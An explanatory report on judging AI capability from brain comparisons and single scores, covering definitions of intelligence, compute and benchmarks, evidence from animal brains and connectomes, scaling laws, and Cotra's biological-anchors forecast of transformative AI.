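# Estimating machine capability from brain comparisons and single measures, and what these leave out of intelligence

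## What does it mean to estimate a machine's capability?

Estimating a machine's capability means using something people can count or test to judge what a computer system can do, or what later systems will be able to do. Two shortcuts dominate. A brain-scale comparison sets a machine's computing power, size or number of connections against an estimate for the human brain to judge how close the machine has come. A single measure is one number that summarises a system's results and is used to represent its overall ability. Critics object that both leave out how a mind is organised, the body it acts through and the surroundings it works in.

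### Capability and intelligence

A capability is what a system can get done on a stated kind of task, under stated conditions. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions. The claim is about these models, this task and these conditions, and it doesn't show that the same models can keep accounts or tidy a kitchen. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of such systems as "jagged", meaning strong on difficult tests and weak on some basic tasks.

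A claim about intelligence is broader because it covers ability in general, including ability on tasks that nobody has listed in advance. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Two different definitions matter most for machines.

The older one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and distilled them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, be it a game, a puzzle or a market, and along with each observation it sends the agent a number, the reward, for how well things are going. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1 and add up the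 agent's expected total over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already do something similar. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a longer polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

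Legg and Hutter admit that no program can compute the formula's K, so anyone who applies the measure has to approximate it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting.

The other definition comes from François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it has had. His reason is that engineers can make a system skilled at a task by writing the knowledge into the program by hand or by supplying endless training data, but neither method makes it better at tasks they did not foresee. Chollet notes that a look-up table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on record could master any video game if someone filled it densely enough. His practical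 example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

Neither definition counts IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world's best chess player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as intelligent, but their reasons differ. Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's formula because it earns nearly all the available reward in chess but little in any other environment, and chess has only a small weight. They rank it below a trivial learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Chollet considers where the program's skill came from rather than how broad it is.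 Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and their skill is good evidence of that ability. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers, so Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

Suppose engineers combined Deep Blue with a thousand other hand-built programs, each for a different game, and added a switch to select the right one. Each added program would raise the system's score on Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't take an agent's inner workings into account. The system would be no more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it still couldn't learn anything new. The two measures differ less for the highest-scoring agents, however, because an agent that did well across all of Legg and Hutter's environments would have to find out which one it was in, which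 is a kind of learning.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's definition written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of human-level AI, warns that the test Chollet built on his definition, a set of abstract visual puzzles, may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Chollet himself concedes that task performance is the right thing to measure when the task is all that anyone wants from the system. For example, someone who needs to know whether a program can break into a bank's computers has little reason to care how it acquired the skill, though this does matter for judging how well the program will do on tasks that nobody has tested.

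### Computing power, training and benchmarks

Brain-scale comparisons need a unit of computation, and the usual one is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point form is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and a power of some base, as in 6.02 × 10²³. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers in that form. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also includes assignments. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so it measures the rate of computation rather than the amount. Many writers use "FLOPS" for either.

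The difference matters because an AI model uses computation at two stages. During training, an algorithm goes through enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and shorter phases of refinement follow. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on producing the model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of their findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. To finish such a run in 100 days, hardware would have to sustain roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes additional computation for every question a user asks.

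A comparison with the brain can therefore mean two things. The brain's operations per second are relevant to what hardware could run a program as capable as a person. The total operations over a whole childhood, if they are relevant at all, relate to what it would take to train such a program. A machine might have enough computing power for one and far too little for the other.

Training compute is also a weaker guide to a model's capability than it once was. Until recently, most gains came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, more of the gains have come from refining models after the main training phase and from using extra computation when they run, for example to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in what they get done because one has longer to work or a better harness,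 the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Single measures rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Chollet lists benchmarks alongside older ways of rating a program: asking human judges, proving from the code that it must succeed, or pitting it against an opponent. Benchmarks became the standard because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models had passed 80% by late 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

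It is less clear how well a benchmark score predicts performance outside the benchmark. If the training data included the questions, the model may have already seen the answers. Developers who optimise for one score also tend to take shortcuts on everything it doesn't measure. Chollet gives the example of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where winning entries are often too specialised to use on the real problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real use. They conclude that a single metric can hardly capture what these systems can do.

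### From computing power, and from a score, to ability

Some estimates infer that a machine can do what a brain does from the fact that it performs as many operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known estimates of this kind, and Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when machines would match people. The inference needs a further premise, that the amount of computation determines what a system can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* finds "obvious weaknesses" in equating intelligence with processing power. It also attributes most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and more investment.

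Those two remarks are compatible because the inference has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, enough computing power guarantees the ability. Hardly anyone would defend that for a machine with no software. In the weak version, once hardware matches the brain, it is no longer the obstacle, and people with plenty of it tend to find programs that make use of it. An objection that refutes the strong version may not refute the weak one.

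The inference from a score starts with behaviour: this system scores X, so it is this capable in general. X may be a result on one test; a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks; or a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate. The unstated premise is that abilities rise and fall together. In people they do to some extent. Results across intelligence tests correlate, which is why a short test can give some information about abilities it doesn't measure. This pattern may or may not hold for machines.

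Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think a single score does not capture a machine's general intelligence. They observe that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody sensible takes this to show that human-level general intelligence has arrived. Their deeper objection is that producing one number requires dividing tasks into kinds and deciding how much each kind counts. If one scheme rates a system at 3.56, they argue, another about as plausible will give a very different figure.

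The two philosophers define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, but disagree with them about whether anyone can add up the results across environments. Legg and Hutter weight each environment by the length of its shortest description, to keep human preferences out of the total. But a weighting can be free of human preferences and still be wrong for a given purpose. An employer or a security agency cares about particular tasks, which may not have short descriptions.

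Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point is also a problem for sceptics about AI. If strength in one ability does not predict strength in others, one absurd mistake is as poor a guide to a system's overall capability as one brilliant result. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

A comparison with physical fitness partly defends the use of single numbers. One person sprints better and another jumps higher, but these abilities correlate strongly enough that "fit" means something. *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that intelligence may work in the same way. Chollet uses the same comparison to show a limit, since the fittest athlete alive is helpless in the deep ocean or on the surface of Venus. Similarly, a general factor found among people doing human tasks is general only within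 that range.

Three objections to such estimates recur in this report. The objection from organisation is that a count of parts or operations omits how a mind's parts are arranged and what procedures they carry out, both of which affect what it can do. The objection from embodiment is that some abilities depend on a body whose senses and movements take part in thinking, so neither computing power nor a written test can adequately measure them. The objection from context is that a system's success depends partly on its tools, instructions and surroundings, so a number describing the system alone is incomplete.

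### Measuring, forecasting and deciding

Measuring a present system and forecasting future ones go wrong in different ways. We can check a measurement by giving the system the task. A measurement fails when the test is unlike the real work, or when the testers give the system poor tools. A forecast has the same weaknesses, and it also assumes that the quantity under study will keep growing as it has and that its link to capability will hold. Bengio and colleagues therefore present four scenarios for 2030 instead of a single prediction. The scenarios come from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and range from stagnation to faster improvement than today.

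People act on both kinds of estimate. AI companies test new models before release and use the results to decide what protections to add. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Forecasts inform slower decisions, such as how much to invest in data centres or when to legislate. Bengio and colleagues call the lawmaker's position an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for proof may leave a society exposed.

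Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's text of July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. Like the inference from computing power, this rule moves from an amount of computation to what a model can do, though it involves no comparison with the brain. Its practical advantage over any benchmark is that it can be applied before there is a finished model to test. Pinsent Masons explain that training on this scale takes so much planning that a company should know in advance that its model will cross the threshold.

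Recital 111 of the AI Act, also on the AI Act Service Desk's site, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold and for updates as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds that include its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses none.

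## Does more computing make a more capable mind, or does organisation matter more?

The objection from organisation starts from the fact that the same amount of computation can get much more done in one program than in another. To put a million names in alphabetical order, a program that compares every name with every other makes about 500 billion comparisons. A program that cuts the list into small pieces, sorts those and merges them makes about 20 million. On the same machine, with the same FLOP/s, the second program finishes about 25,000 times sooner.

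If brains differ in this way from one another or from computers, we can infer little about which is more capable from how much each computes. Estimates of the human brain's rate of computation range over several powers of ten, but the objection would stand even if we had an exact figure.

People who rely on such comparisons don't deny this, but they expect evolution and training to find good uses for extra capacity.

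### Elephants, whales and ravens

Heavier brains don't reliably make cleverer animals. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, and *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that it also has three times as many neurons, 257 billion against a human average of 86 billion. Correcting for body size doesn't help much. The usual correction, the encephalization quotient, compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body size. It puts elephants level with camels and ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, even though great apes think more flexibly.

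Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5% of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in ours. The elephant has 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. The surplus may be related to the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle fibre, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*.

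Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex. The evidence for this is thinner than it looks. They examined only one elephant, and it refutes their earlier proposal, which was to count neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. Whales are a problem for the cortex-only version. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number, though the gap may be smaller because the study used a different counting method. Anyone who counts neurons in one region and ignores them in another also partly accepts that organisation matters.

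Comparative tests offer a better check than our impressions of which animals are clever. In the cylinder test, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep going to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) used this and a similar test on 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted success. Kabadayi and colleagues then gave the cylinder test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that all three matched the great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400.

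Neuron counts partly explain the abilities of small-brained birds. *Bird brains* summarises findings by Olkowicz and colleagues that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, with a larger share of them in the forebrain. But a raven has only about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex, while a chimpanzee's cortex has several times as many. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, eight hand-raised ravens nevertheless did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a broad set of tasks. The sample was small, and tasks that both apes and ravens can attempt may not test the abilities that the apes' extra neurons support.

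The raven's forebrain is also laid out differently. According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, its neurons sit in dense clusters rather than in layers like those of a mammal's cortex, although some bird sensory areas show signs of layers and columns too. So a mind doesn't need a mammal's anatomy to solve these problems. This is evidence against one version of the objection, that a machine would have to copy the layout of the human brain to match its abilities.

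Quantity still matters to some extent. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a finding by Sol and colleagues that bird species with larger brains and more neurons in the pallium more often invent new ways of feeding and behaving. Across species, the number of forebrain neurons seems to be a better guide to capability than brain mass, but the exceptions are large enough to matter when extending the comparison to machines.

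### Brain size and test scores in people

Human brains share a general plan, so comparing people holds much of the organisation constant. Brain size correlates with test scores, but only modestly, and it should predict them well if quantity were nearly all that mattered. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) derived a general factor from four cognitive tests used in a large British health study. They found that it correlated with total brain volume, measured from scans, at 0.276, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Over 18,000 people contributed a scan and at least one test.

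Brain volume accounts for under 8% of the variation in test scores, a share found by squaring the correlation. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about four IQ points above average, so brain size is almost no help in guessing how a person will do.

Earlier estimates of the correlation between brain volume and intelligence range from 0.19 to 0.39. Cox and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 8,036 people that found 0.24, and a reanalysis limited to healthy adults that found 0.31 overall and 0.39 in studies with the best tests. An earlier analysis of UK Biobank found 0.19 using a single short test. Poor tests weaken the measured correlation, so the true figure probably lies in the upper part of this range. Even at 0.39, volume would account for only 15% of the variation in intelligence.

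Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. If volume had the same effect between the sexes as it has within them, men would score about six IQ points higher, but studies find little or no difference. Either some other property of the brain compensates, or volume is partly a marker for something else, such as health in early life. The sexes may also differ in how strongly brain size correlates with IQ. Cox and colleagues found no significant difference, but *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found one in UK Biobank, and found no significant correlation for men in two of the cohorts it studied.

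The sample is also limited, because everyone in it was of White European ancestry and aged between 44 and 81, and people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be healthier than average. Volume also doesn't show how many neurons a brain has. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, with averages ranging from about 10 to 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

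### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. It contains far more information about a brain's organisation than a neuron count does, so it shows how much we must know about that organisation to predict behaviour.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the obvious place to try. It is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in software, gives 300. John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron micrographs. They recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects the next, and about 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly.

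The map let biologists trace likely pathways and then test them. For instance, they followed the wiring and killed candidate cells with a laser to work out which neurons carry the signal from a touch on the worm's head to the muscles that make it back away. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan, Vértes and colleagues calculated from the map that a neuron called PDB, which had no known role in movement, should have one. Worms without PDB did bend differently.

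Predicting what the whole nervous system would do has proved much harder. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the entire animal. Its worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals run only from the simulated neurons to the body, and that it can't yet find food by smell or learn. BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, also sends signals back to the neurons, so its simulated worm can sense its surroundings and zigzag toward an attractive chemical. It models 136 of the neurons, and its builders had to tune the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from live worms.

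Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's connectome predicts the way signals spread. In 113 worms, they switched on neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, or two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then compared these measurements with predictions from a standard model of signal spread based on the connectome. The wiring carried some information, since pairs with a direct connection were more likely to respond. But for the size of the responses, the agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was below zero, so guessing the average every time would have done better. Fitting the strength of each connection, and whether it excites or inhibits, improved the agreement but left it poor.

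This is partly because worm neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells they have no connection with. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutants that lack one major form of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. An anatomical connectome can't show these signals, and it often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, so the wiring may predict responses better or worse in a crawling worm.

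Modellers have had more success with the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's central brain using a connectome of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. They fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming were correct. (Philip Shiu is an author of both works.) Besides the wiring, the model used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The tests covered circuits that biologists already understood well, and the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike real neurons.

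Research on flies also shows how wiring and learning can work together. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths until it could detect motion in film clips. The trained network predicted how 32 well-studied types of neuron respond. With the same wiring but random strengths, it still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but not which direction of movement they respond to. With training but only a coarse map of connections between cell types, it did badly. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* gives the general reason, which is that one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity, and that recordings from even a few neurons can narrow them down.

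Simulating a brain takes knowledge of how it works as well as computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can deliver, although the simulation would need several times the chip's memory. Nobody has built a working mouse brain in software, because nobody knows enough about how its neurons are connected and what they do. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense connectome is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and inferring what neurons do from their structure remains an unsolved problem. Researchers have run simulations of highly simplified neurons at close to the scale of a human brain on large clusters of chips, but these only tested whether the hardware could run them.

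Copying a brain requires knowing how it is organised, but this doesn't settle whether machines will match people, because an engineer can train a system from scratch without that knowledge.

### Can training supply the organisation?

The standard reply to the objection is the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen set out in a 2020 essay of that name. It holds that a fairly simple learning program, given enough data and compute, develops the organisation it needs without anyone designing it. More compute would then lead to more ability because training uses it to find better procedures. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) supports this with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields spent years building their own understanding into programs, but more general methods that made better use of faster computers outperformed them.

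Researchers can see training produce a procedure in a network small enough to analyse in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised the examples, but with much more training it began to answer correctly on pairs it had never seen. They examined its weights and found that it did this by representing numbers as angles on a circle and adding them by rotation, using sines and cosines. Nobody had programmed this method in, and the number of connections had not changed.

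Larger models improve with compute in a regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As long as neither data nor model size held it back, the loss L fell with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The relation held over many powers of ten, and making a network deeper or wider at the same overall size made little difference. Small drops in loss can bring large gains on particular tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI researchers reported that a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, while the version with 175 billion, built to nearly the same design, almost always got them right.

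However, those regularities hold for a given network design and way of training, and changing either changes the result. Kaplan and colleagues also found that an older type of network, the LSTM, made poorer use of long passages than the transformers behind today's language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared two transformers that used about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and scored 60% on a broad set of exam questions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but trained on over four times as much text, and it scored about 67%.

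OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, are a more striking case because the later model probably used less training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had focused on refining a smaller model after the main training phase. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI reported scores of about 71% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

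Some of that gain comes from the computation GPT-5 does when it works through a long chain of steps before answering, which the training total leaves out. With this reasoning switched off, OpenAI reported a score of about 78%, still ahead of GPT-4.5. The total would also leave out the computation used for any larger models that helped produce GPT-5's training data. The comparison shows that ranking two models by training compute alone can put the less capable one first. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more again.

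In the scaling hypothesis's own formula, an exponent of 0.05 means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, so progress by scale alone gets expensive quickly. The formula also predicts loss rather than abilities, so it can't be used to predict which tasks the next model will manage. Training, moreover, favours only organisation that helps with the data and goals the developers supply.

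### From chimpanzee to human

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, draw on human evolution to argue that a modest change in a brain can produce an enormous change in ability. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have broadly the same parts. The two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards. Yet humans have built cities and power stations, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that evolution did not run into sharply diminishing returns, so we shouldn't assume that AI developers will. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom attributes humanity's position to a "modest advantage in general intelligence".

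The argument can support either side of the dispute about organisation. If the extra neurons made the difference, it suggests that more computing power makes a machine more capable. If a change in how the neurons were organised made the difference, the right idea could make a machine far more capable without more hardware, and limits on computing power might not keep progress slow.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes what the comparison measures. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that most of what people can do and chimpanzees cannot comes from culture accumulated over thousands of generations, rather than from individual cleverness, and that the advantage shrinks without that culture. The explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, on land where Aboriginal people lived well. They had learned to eat a local fern called nardoo but not how to prepare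 it safely, and it failed to nourish them however much they ate. Henrich also cites an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others.

Adult humans, unlike toddlers, would beat any chimpanzee on the physical tasks too, though they have had decades of culture by then. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or read, so something in the human brain makes accumulated culture possible. Bostrom grants that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. The remaining dispute is whether each further improvement in the brain brought a large gain of its own, or whether our ancestors crossed a threshold once, after which knowledge accumulated with little further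 change in the brain.

If it was a threshold, AI may not have a similar leap ahead, because language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, adds in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for science or technology, so their descendants could improve very quickly once selection began to favour the abilities that science and technology require. AI developers have been working toward useful abilities all along, so he expects them to have made many of the easy gains already.

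## Have forecasts based on the brain been right?

The early forecasts have failed or are still open. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted such machines for the late 2020s. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), all three based their forecasts on the brain's operations per second. This measure leaves out the computation needed for training.

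In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when someone could afford it. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", for example by automating the work of science. That isn't quite the same as human-level AI, though people who discuss the forecast often treat the two as the same.

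### Six guesses at the training compute

Nobody knew how much computation such training would need, so Cotra made six guesses. Each starts from a quantity in biology, called a biological anchor, and assumes that developers use the algorithms of 2020.

Three of the guesses start from the human brain's rate of computation. Drawing on an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, she took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central figure and raised it tenfold to allow for human designs being less efficient than the brain. In existing networks, each parameter takes part in a fairly constant number of operations. If the same were true of a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

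Larger networks need more training examples, and some examples cost more than others. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A model learning to run a company might have to work for months before anyone could judge the result. Cotra calls this delay the effective horizon length. She measures it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the amount of thinking a person would do in a second. Her formula is:

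training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's computation per subjective second and H is the horizon length. The rest of the formula is the number of examples a network with P parameters needs, where K and α come from experience with existing networks. She put α at about 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, so she calculated the median requirement for three ranges. It is 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons (one second to about 17 minutes), 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons (17 minutes to about 12 days), and 10³⁸ FLOP for long horizons (centred on a year). A skill that takes a long time to exercise doesn't always need a long horizon. OpenAI Five learned to win at Dota 2 with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a game, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

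The genome anchor keeps the brain's rate of computation and the long horizons but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, because evolution searched through compact genomes, which then built large brains. This gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, so by the same reasoning, training a system that picks up new video games as people do should have cost only about $2 million. Nobody had managed to do this.

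For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because networks need far more experience than children do. She estimated that GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 such lifetimes.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Ajeya Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose neurons together perform 10,000 FLOP/s by her estimate. Multiplying these three figures gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

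Finally, Cotra discounted the smallest amounts of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million. If that were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would already have built it. She ruled out anything below that level and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP and hardly changed most of the other medians.

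| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The probabilities are her own judgments, and she expected other people's to differ. Much of the table doesn't come from biology. The number of examples comes from experiments on neural networks, and the discount on small amounts from an argument about markets.

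### From computation to a date

To get a date, she projected how much computation a developer could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the FLOP needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. After 2025, these trends together would multiply effective compute by a little under 2.5 each year.

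*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky gives slightly later dates, with more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

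Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to the model in 2023. AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up that research, which leads to better systems. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

### Growth was faster than the model assumed

Alexander thinks even 2043 now looks late. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which compared the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's data show 10.7. Epoch's figure combines 3.6 times as much computation each year with algorithms that become 3 times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the trend toward longer training runs and expected algorithms to improve by about 30%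 a year instead of 200%. The error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten.

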